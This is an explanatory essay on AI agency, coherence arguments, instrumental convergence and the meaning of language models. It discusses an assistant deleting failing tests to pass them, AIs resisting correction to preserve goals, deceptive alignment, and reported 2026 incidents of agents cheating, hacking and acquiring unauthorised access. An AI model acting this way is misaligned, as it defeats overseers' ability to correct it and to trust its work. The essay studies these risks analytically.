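# Whether AI systems are coherent agents with goals of their own, and what this means for teaching them human values

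## What it means to ask whether an AI has goals

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave in line with human values, whether or not the systems hold those values themselves. People who work on it often describe it as teaching. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), a paper about robots that keep learning while in use, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues write of "teaching autonomous systems what we find important". In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the research, human teachers give the machine feedback, sometimes make teaching errors, and need some way to find out what the machine has learned.

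Teaching normally involves a single learner with aims of its own, and it is not obvious that an AI system contains one. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from the writing of enormous numbers of people, can imitate a great many of them, and runs in countless conversations at once. This raises the questions of whether an AI system contains such a learner and whether talk of teaching it human values depends on there being one. Van Lier and colleagues give some reason to think it doesn't fully depend on one, because they distinguish a system whose conduct aligns with human values from a system that shares them. They argue that only sharing the values would require a moral agent, one that chooses to follow moral standards, and they doubt that anyone can build one at present.

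### A goal that may be neither final nor the system's own

A programmer has a program that fails some of its tests, which are short routines that check whether it gives the right answers. The programmer tells a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and edits software, to make the tests pass. The assistant reads the code, runs the tests, and then keeps editing and retesting until they all pass.

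In the most minimal sense, an agent is a system that acts to bring about outcomes. The coding assistant qualifies because it tries another repair when one fails and stops when the tests pass. Part of the dispute is over how much more the word requires. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal records the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre's account of how the two fields use the word differently. Computer scientists call a system an agent if it carries out goal-directed tasks using tools, reasoning and current information, whereas philosophers usually require it to pursue its own ends.

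A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. For the programmer, passing tests are instrumental, since what the programmer wants is software that works. For the assistant it is harder to say. One clue would be its behaviour when the two outcomes come apart, because there is a quick way to make a failing test pass, which is to delete it. An assistant that deletes the test was probably not after working software. An assistant that leaves it alone, and reports that the test itself contains a mistake, probably was not after passing tests for their own sake. (Probably, because a single deletion could also come from a plain misunderstanding.)

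A system's own goal is one that originates in the system rather than with its designers or users. When a programmer gives a coding assistant a task, the goal comes from the programmer. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, discuss nearly the same case, an engineer who gives a coding agent its task, and judge that humans still specify most of such systems' goals. The systems have freedom in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. For example, the assistant may decide that it must first find the function that reads dates, a step the programmer did not specify.

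Whether a goal is final is therefore a separate question from whether it is the system's own. The search for the date function is the assistant's own idea, but only a means. If training had instilled a desire for users' approval, that desire might be final even though it came from the developers. Some writers use "intrinsic goal" for both ideas, which hides the difference. What makes a goal one's own is also less clear than it seems, since humans did not choose their biology or upbringing either. The philosopher Jeff Sebo made this point at the symposium and warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people.

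### How developers make such an assistant

Developers across the industry train AI systems in much the same stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, they feed it vast amounts of text. The network predicts how each passage continues, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text.

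Predicting text well can require some understanding of its subject. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model cannot continue correctly without some grasp of multiplication. Similarly, continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some understanding of what each of them wants. But a base model that receives the line "please make these tests pass" won't necessarily help, because it continues the document, and the most likely continuation may be another message from an annoyed programmer.

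The simplest remedy is for developers to write the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model continue the text from the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues describe an early version that put fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made helpful text the likely continuation.

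Post-training then changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the developers' software rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human judgements or an automatic check. For code, an obvious check is to run the tests, so the outcome the programmer requests may closely resemble one that training has already rewarded many times. Post-training refines what researchers call a persona, a character with traits, beliefs and aims that a language model can simulate. Users mainly interact with the persona called the Assistant.

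Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, turns it into what the industry calls an "AI agent". The model writes a command, such as one to run the tests. The scaffolding executes it and adds the result to a record of the job, which the model reads before writing the next command. This repeats until the work is finished or someone stops it. The record grows, but the model's weights typically don't change during the job. Usually nobody has written "make the tests pass" into the network as a goal, so any goal the system has must come from the combination of the developers' rewards for certain outputs and the user's request.

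### Three properties that go by the name of coherence

Much of the argument about AI goals concerns whether AI behaviour is coherent, and the word covers at least three different properties.

Preference coherence means that choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose a coding assistant compares possible repairs two at a time, and prefers a rewrite to a patch, a patch to a new software library, and the new library to a rewrite. Its preferences are incoherent because no ranking fits all three choices.

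Consistency across attempts is a matter of what happens when the same system tries the same task again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured it by running models on each task, in most cases at least thirty times. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the mistake the model makes on average, and variance is the scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, where the model errs the same way every time, to 1, where all its error is scatter. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed as a row of ones and zeros, and measured error as the mean squared distance from a row of all ones.

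Two hypothetical assistants each fail two tests out of ten on every attempt. The first always fails the same two, so its error of 0.2 is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails a different pair each time, so that in the long run it fails every test in a fifth of its attempts. Its error is also 0.2, but squared bias accounts for only 0.04 of that and variance for the other 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Low error-incoherence does not prove that a system has a goal, though. The first assistant may fail the same two tests because it does not know how leap years work.

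A system has unity of purpose when its actions do not undermine one another, because it trades off its goals in a fairly stable way. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) treats this unity as an ingredient of agency. If the programmer wants the program to be fast as well as correct, an assistant without this unity might add a store of earlier results to speed it up, which breaks a test. It might then remove the store to fix the test, find the program slow, and put the store back.

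An assistant that went round this loop in all thirty attempts would be perfectly consistent across attempts but would have no unity of purpose. Another might have unity without consistency, following a single sensible plan within each attempt but a different plan each time, with different tests still failing at the end. The assistant with circular preferences among the three repairs could still do focused, repeatable work on any job where only one of them was possible. And an assistant that ranked the repairs without contradiction when asked might still switch aimlessly between them when it had to carry them out.

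Whether a system counts as coherent also depends on what one expects to stay the same. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay that measures coherence by how similar a system's goal is from one decision to the next, describes a language model that adapts its answers to each user's politics. Its opinions contradict one another, but it may have the single goal of pleasing whoever is asking. Similarly, under the definition in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still be one persona, provided that their values stay consistent.

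### Behaviour or inner workings

Suppose that the coding assistant did well on all three counts. Philosophers would still disagree about whether it wanted the tests to pass.

Interpretationism, whose best-known source is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) illustrates the idea with a chess program, whose moves are easier to understand if we suppose that it aims to capture the opponent's queen. By contrast, supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right predicts nothing new, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring. The coding assistant is closer to the chess program. If it aims to pass tests, we should expect it to rerun them after each edit and to change its approach when they fail, and it does both. An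 interpretationist can ask whether a different goal would predict more, but needs no further fact about the machinery to attribute a goal.

Representational realism is the view that having beliefs and goals requires internal states that represent them and help cause behaviour. For a realist, good predictions are evidence of such states, but not proof. Dung illustrates what could be missing with a distinction from animal research between goal-directed and habitual control. A system under goal-directed control represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses accordingly. Under habitual control, it has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. A coding assistant might rerun the tests after every edit out of something like habit, without representing passing tests as a valuable outcome. Psychologists test for the difference in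 animals by making the reward undesirable and seeing whether the animal still works for it. A rough equivalent would be to let the assistant discover halfway through the job that the tests are obsolete, and see whether it keeps running them. Researchers can also look for the representations inside the network.

### Agency in several dimensions

Dung proposes giving each system a profile across five dimensions of agency, rather than a yes-or-no answer or a single score.

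| Dimension | Least that counts | Fuller form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | There are states that the system seeks in many situations and restores after a disturbance | Goal-directed control, as opposed to habit |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge, and develops goals that its designer did not intend |
| Efficacy | It affects its surroundings itself, perhaps under human supervision | It acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
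| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps to others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | It acts for reasons: it has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them | Dung sets no separate higher grade |

A system needs a minimum of goal-directedness to be an agent at all, but the other four dimensions can vary separately. Dung judges that a language model that only returns text has neither autonomy nor efficacy, since it waits for a prompt and somebody else must act on what it writes. Scaffolding lets the coding assistant change files itself, which gives it some efficacy, and it works through long series of steps, but it still waits for the programmer to begin. A cat needs no prompting and picks up new preferences over its life, though it presumably doesn't plan as far ahead as the assistant. On this account, we can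 say which of the two is more of an agent only if one at least equals the other on every dimension and exceeds it on some.

Chai and Railton propose a similar scheme with seven capacities, including representation, learning and autonomy. They are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as we remember how limited its abilities are.

Such profiles make disagreements more precise, but they cannot end all of them. Dung assumes that an artificial system could in principle be an agent, reasoning that an account which ruled this out could not describe how AI systems differ from one another. Someone who thinks that only living things have purposes of their own will reject that assumption. Dung's five dimensions also do not include unity of purpose.

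### Five views

Five views of the matter compete, each with roots in a different field.

- From decision theory comes the expectation that sufficiently capable AI will become a coherent pursuer of goals, a picture that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a sceptical treatment, sums up as a "unitary optimizer".
- A view with roots in linguistics is that language models reproduce patterns in text without meaning or aims, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took a similar position at the symposium that Facal reports, denying them beliefs, desires and intentions.
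- Some philosophers of mind hold, on the contrary, that language models already have beliefs and desires.
- Among AI researchers, Marks and colleagues ascribe goals to the Assistant, a character that the model plays, much more readily than to the model itself.
- Writers who start from living things answer that AI systems have purposes but not their own, and Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, likewise deny current systems genuine agency because their objectives are pre-programmed.

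## The view that capable AI will become a coherent pursuer of goals

People who hold the view with roots in decision theory expect AI systems to come closer to having one consistent set of aims as they grow more capable, until a system picks its actions by how well they serve its goals. They need not think that today's chatbots already have such a set. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) speak for the research scientists of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They call it very likely that a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, would be goal-oriented, and very likely that its goals would be wrong. They expect human extinction if anyone builds one with anything like current methods.

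Most of the original case comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and many essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It begins with a theorem about choice that is not specific to computers.

### From consistent choices to a utility function

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choices under uncertainty fit a single numerical scale. They considered choices between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Below, $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, $L \sim M$ means that it finds them equally good, and $pL + (1-p)M$ is a gamble that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $M$ otherwise. There are four axioms.

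| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | $L \succeq M$ or $M \succeq L$ |
| Transitivity | Its comparisons never run in a circle | If $L \succeq M$ and $M \succeq N$, then $L \succeq N$ |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle | If $L \succeq M \succeq N$, then $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1 |
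| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides doesn't change the comparison | $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$, for every $p$ above 0 and up to 1 |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$, a rule that gives each outcome $x_i$ a number, such that

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \ge \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

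where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of $x_i$ under $L$ and $M$. Each sum is an expected utility, an average of the utilities weighted by probability. The choice of zero and unit is free, as with temperature scales, but the axioms fix everything else.

Suppose the coding assistant prefers a rewrite to a patch and a patch to a new library, and (unlike the circular assistant in the last section) also prefers the rewrite to the library. We can set the utility of the rewrite at 1 and that of the library at 0. If the assistant finds a guaranteed patch just as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the rewrite and a 30% chance of the library, the patch has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict choices we have not seen. The assistant will not trade the patch for an even chance of the rewrite or the library, which has a utility of 0.5, but it will if the chance of the rewrite rises to 80%.

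The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms and does not show that anything bad happens to agents that violate them. Also, $u$ summarizes the agent's preferences, and the agent need not contain any such table of numbers.

### Money pumps and the pressure towards consistency

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again but has lost $3, and it is willing to repeat the same trades.

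AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a version of the money-pump argument in which an agent has circular preferences among an apple, a pear and a quince. The agent wants all of the fruit, and money buys fruit, so losing money to a trader leaves it worse off by its own standards. Even without a trader, a coding assistant with circular preferences among repairs could waste computing time switching between them.

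Philosophers and economists have also devised money pumps for agents that violate the other axioms. Together these are called coherence arguments, and their supposed conclusion is that an agent that avoids every sure loss must be maximising expected utility.

For coherence arguments to apply to real AI systems, some process must make those systems coherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways that might happen. A system may detect and revise its own wasteful preferences. Its designers, or a training process that selects for success, may remove them. Or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. Omohundro relied mainly on the first of these. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) attributes a version of the second to Yudkowsky, in which optimisation penalises sure losses and so eliminates the agents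 that suffer them.

### Training that produces a searcher

Another argument for the same forecast is based on machine learning and doesn't need the axioms. Hubinger and colleagues set it out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper predates today's chatbots, and much of the later discussion of hidden goals in AI uses its vocabulary.

Suppose developers train a network to get through mazes and reward it only for reaching the exit. The network could store a list of turns for each training maze, but the list would take up a lot of its capacity and fail in any new maze. It could instead learn a general procedure of considering possible paths, checking which one reaches the exit, and taking it. This procedure is more compact and works in new mazes, so training may favour it, even though the developers never specified that the network should search.

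Hubinger and colleagues call a network of this kind a mesa-optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented within the system. The training algorithm is also an optimiser, and its objective is the reward. Nothing guarantees that the two objectives match. If the exit was always beside a red door during training, a network that searches for red doors gets the same reward as one that searches for exits.

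*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a real case of such a mismatch. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it in places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This is good evidence that a trained system can pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. It is weaker evidence for mesa-optimisation, because an agent could keep collecting keys out of habit, without searching over plans.

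Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that has the wrong objective and understands that it is in training. Such a network might do what its trainers want so that they don't change its objective, and then stop once training ends. They called this deceptive alignment.

If this route works, it supports a stronger conclusion than the coherence arguments do. Those arguments concern whether a utility function fits a system's choices, which may be enough for an interpretationist to say that the system has a goal. A representational realist requires the goal to be represented inside the system, and a mesa-optimiser meets that requirement by definition.

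### Why the values would have to come first

Neither route lets us predict what the goals would be. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a very capable system could have almost any final goal. But he and Omohundro thought we could still predict some of its instrumental goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

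Tarsney's list of commonly proposed instrumental goals includes staying in operation, gaining resources and information, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's options open. For example, a robot cannot fetch coffee or do much else if someone has switched it off. In *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky imagines a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that the machine was designed without knowing its purpose, because so many purposes would lead to something like it.

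The candidate that matters most for teaching values is the preservation of final goals. Take Bostrom's stock example, an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it expects to make a million of them if its developers leave it alone, and a thousand if they change its goal to making staples. It assesses the change by the goal that it has now, which gives staples no value, so it prefers to be left alone. If it could resist with even a 1% chance of success, and at no other cost, the expected number of paperclips would be

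$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

which is more than a thousand. The same reasoning applies to an AI with a goal that is nearly right. An AI that wants people to report being happy would, on this reasoning, resist developers who tried to make it want them to be happy.

While a system is weak, this doesn't matter much, because the developers can retrain it whatever it prefers. Once it can resist, they can correct it only if its existing goals lead it to accept correction. So on this view, the developers must give the system either the right values or a lasting willingness to accept correction before it can resist. Good behaviour before then isn't reliable evidence that they have succeeded, since a system with the wrong goals also has a reason to behave well until it can resist.

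How much has to be right by then is disputed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, partly a critique of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, the standard is lower, but developers would still have to meet it in time.

### Whether being coherent means having goals

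Any sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this observation the centre of a reply to the coherence arguments in 2018. Let $h$ be a complete history of what a system does and what happens around it, and let $h^*$ be the history that in fact occurs. Then define

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. Grace retells Shah's example of a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. We can describe it as wanting exactly those twitches at those moments, which makes its behaviour coherent. The money pump argument has the same problem, because the agent that lost money may have liked swapping things. Grace compares this agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and who would not think the airline had exploited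 them.

If every possible behaviour is coherent, we cannot predict from a future AI's coherence alone how it will behave, including whether it will gather resources or resist correction. Grace notes that another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, agrees. To predict its behaviour, we must also assume something about what its utility function covers. For example, if the function covers only the money and fruit that an agent ends up with, circular trading is a mistake. But this is an assumption about what the agent wants, and we cannot derive it from the axioms.

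In her reply to Shah, Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it is still informative because it makes some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences the system actually has.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for \$5 a week. It agrees to a \$7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then accepts \$1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays \$6 for less than the \$5 membership offered. The program probably wants both a good membership and to save money, but weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, though it could simply prefer this exact series of purchases. If its weighing does shift, both its own preferences and its owner's give it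 a reason to change.

Grace guesses that a creature becoming more coherent will mostly keep its existing goals and get better at achieving them because it wastes less. If it trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is unlikely to develop a passion for a particular sequence of trades or an unrelated activity. If she is right, pressure towards coherence tends to make systems more goal-directed in the ordinary sense, although Shah's twitching creature remains possible.

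This answer seems to rebut the claim that coherence tells us nothing, but it assumes that the system has preferences, which its behaviour may or may not reveal. Grace defends the assumption with an example of two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to move off once the couple settle their argument. The example is a good reason to think that what is inside a system matters, but it doesn't show whether AI systems have anything like the couple's wishes. Grace says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature without preferences.

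She also acknowledges that the pressure may be weak. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and are still reliably incoherent in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so holding both preferences violates the independence axiom.

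AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for, lists the conditions an entity must meet before it reforms itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic enough chance of loss to prioritise the problem, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Most current systems fail the last condition in one sense, because their weights stay fixed during a job. Developers can change the weights between versions, but they will be looking for useful behaviour and will remove an inconsistency only if it interferes with that.

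### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a different objection to the coherence arguments. He argues that the cited theorems do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to justify those axioms, and Thornley's counterexample to them is an agent that violates completeness.

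Having no preference between two things is different from finding them equally good. Suppose that a programmer has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, because each is better in ways that are hard to compare. Adding €100 a year to the Lisbon salary would probably not make the programmer prefer Lisbon. If the programmer had found the jobs exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the preferred choice.

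That gap seems to expose the programmer to a money pump. Suppose A+ is the Lisbon job with the extra €100, A is the same job without it, and B is the Oslo job. The programmer prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Starting with A+, the programmer could willingly swap it for B and then swap B for A, ending up €100 a year worse off.

Under Thornley's solution, the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. After giving up A+ for B, the programmer refuses to trade B for A, and so avoids the sure loss. The programmer's preferences still have a gap, and no utility function fits them, because it would have to give B the same number as both A+ and A while giving A+ a higher number than A.

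A drawback of the rule is that the agent must take account of its past. Tarsney's expected-utility maximiser chooses among the futures open to it by a fixed ranking, whatever it chose earlier. Thornley's agent may respond differently to the same offer depending on what it has already turned down. It's hard to see why this would leave the agent worse off, or why training would remove it, though some people will find it irrational.

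The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximisation for the sake of his proofs and partly defends the fears about power-seeking, but he is sceptical that optimisation will force agents to maximise expected utility, citing Thornley and Bales.

Some gaps in an agent's preferences could be useful for alignment. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up to stay on, so it would lack self-preservation, one of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether real models have preferences complete or consistent enough for any of this to apply to them.

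### From useful to sought

Even if a capable AI did maximise expected utility over outcomes in the world, the argument that it would seek power involves several steps that Thorstad thinks are easy to confuse. Money, for example, is useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that people will pursue it whenever they can, and still less that they will do so however much it harms others. Thorstad has plenty of use for money but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might likewise find power useful and still refuse to harm people for it. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

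The best-known attempt at a proof of something like instrumental convergence is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a state $s$ as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, across the various rewards it might care about:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

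Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, $V^*_R$ is the total reward from acting optimally from then on, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

A simplified version of their example shows how this works. An agent can switch itself off for good, or go through a doorway (which carries no reward) into a room with two spots and stay in either one for ever. The three final states are given rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in random order. The power of being off is the average reward of a single state, which is 2. The power of standing in the doorway is the average of the better of two states, about 2.67. In four of the six possible assignments, the best state is in the room, so a sufficiently patient agent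 would avoid switching itself off. This proportion rises with more spots in the room.

Thorstad replies by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep in different ways and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the room has two spots, the best of the eleven is in Dreamland nine times out of eleven. By the same counting, most agents would choose to go there, and developers could remove the threat by offering them Dreamland. If that seems silly because any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want. The objection is effective against applying the theorem to real AI systems, but it does not show that the theorem is false.

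Turner has since criticized some uses of his own result. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a system's goal. Reward changes the network during training, and what the network then does is a separate matter. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner responds to a related claim from Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger, that the danger lies in hard tasks themselves. Bensinger argues that most plans for accomplishing something like copying a human brain into a computer would also kill everyone. Turner answers that an AI doesn't draw its plans at random. If safe plans exist but are harder to find, one AI might accept a lower chance of success and keep looking for a safe plan, while another might not.

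A commenter on that essay replied with a good analogy. If you close a sliding door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost never trap 55% of the particles on one side. A device could in principle track the particles and work the door to sort them, but the rarity of lopsided arrangements is still the right explanation of why you will fail. Perhaps the rarity of safe plans similarly explains why an AI's plan would be unsafe. That depends on how far training steers an AI towards safe plans, which we can't learn by counting plans.

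Two decision-theoretic studies reach conclusions between those of the two sides. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours some choices, including those that keep options open. By Tarsney's account, however, Gallow doesn't find that it favours power-seeking. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney draws utility functions at random, treating all outcomes alike, and proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses. But he also proves that no such notion of power can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations we can't use it to predict what an agent will choose without knowing more about the agent's goals. It is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the case that worries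 Yudkowsky most.

These proofs use randomness to represent ignorance, but developers aren't wholly ignorant, since they train systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people approve of. Thorstad thinks this training makes catastrophic goals much less likely. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is fair evidence against the old picture of a machine that follows instructions so literally that it causes disaster. But it is poor evidence about what a system would do with real power, because a model that understands morality can give the right answer whatever its goals are.

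The deadline for teaching values depends on an AI preserving its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. It requires an agent only to take the means to the goals it has. If the paperclip maker drops its goal, it doesn't violate that requirement, because it no longer has the goal. A defender of Bostrom can answer that the paperclip maker decides whether to allow the change while it still wants paperclips, and can foresee that the change will lead to fewer of them. So the objection looks more persuasive for goals that an agent simply lets lapse than for changes it could foresee and prevent.

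### Instrumental convergence after the incidents of 2026

Until 2026, this debate had few real cases to go on. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began to break loose within OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. By its account, swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. Resources and survival are both on the list of convergent goals.

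In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (October 2026) drew a very different lesson. Arepo, a non-expert writing after a few hundred hours of study, thinks the concept is one of a class of sweeping predictions that were made before there was any evidence and have rarely come true. Arepo argues that it has been defined so vaguely that it may never have predicted anything in particular, and that even on the most charitable reading it is a poor model of how AI behaves. Arepo makes the same criticism of how safety researchers used the concept to explain the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The essay recommends a framework based more on evidence, and Arepo warns that relying on the old one may do harm, for instance by supporting warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

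The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because being useful for many goals is very different from being pursued regardless of the consequences. But it applies less to Tarsney's version, since his definitions and the limits he proves are precise. If agents given ordinary tasks seek resources and access that nobody granted them, Omohundro and Bostrom were at least right about what to look for.

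They may still have been wrong about the cause. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning, or the character a model has come to play, could give the model a tendency to seek power that does not come from reasoning about how to achieve its goals. Such a model might be very good at hacking but bad at judging whether a hack served any larger plan, so it could take dangerous steps towards a takeover that had no plausible chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger of rational power-seeking, because less capable systems could pose it.

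On the original view, an agent seeks access because access helps with something else, so it should stop seeking it once the access becomes useless. On Taylor's account, it might keep seeking it anyway. Researchers could test which account fits by making the access worthless partway through a task and seeing whether the agent still tries to get it. Psychologists test for habits in animals in the same way.

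## The view that language models produce text without meaning or aims

The forecast in the last section is about what capable AI will want. Some linguists, philosophers and critics of the industry think it is a mistake to apply words like "want" to a language model. On their view, a model has learned which words tend to follow which, and its output looks like speech only because people wrote the text it learned from. They think the model isn't trying to communicate or achieve anything.

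### Form, meaning and the octopus

The best-known statement of the case is *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page, sounds and bytes in a file. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things that speakers want to get across:

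$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of intents. Each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ matches an expression with an intent it can convey, such as "it's cold in here" with a wish for someone to shut the window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a model can't work out $M$ from pre-training, however many expressions it receives, because it never receives the intents paired with them.

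They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English. But it is excellent at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

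The octopus handles small talk well, because B made plenty of similar remarks. Next, A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but it can offer general praise, since B often reacted to A's projects that way, and A may be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that only A is then making sense of the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus fails because it can't connect "bear" and "stick" with real things and how they behave, as it would need to do to answer.

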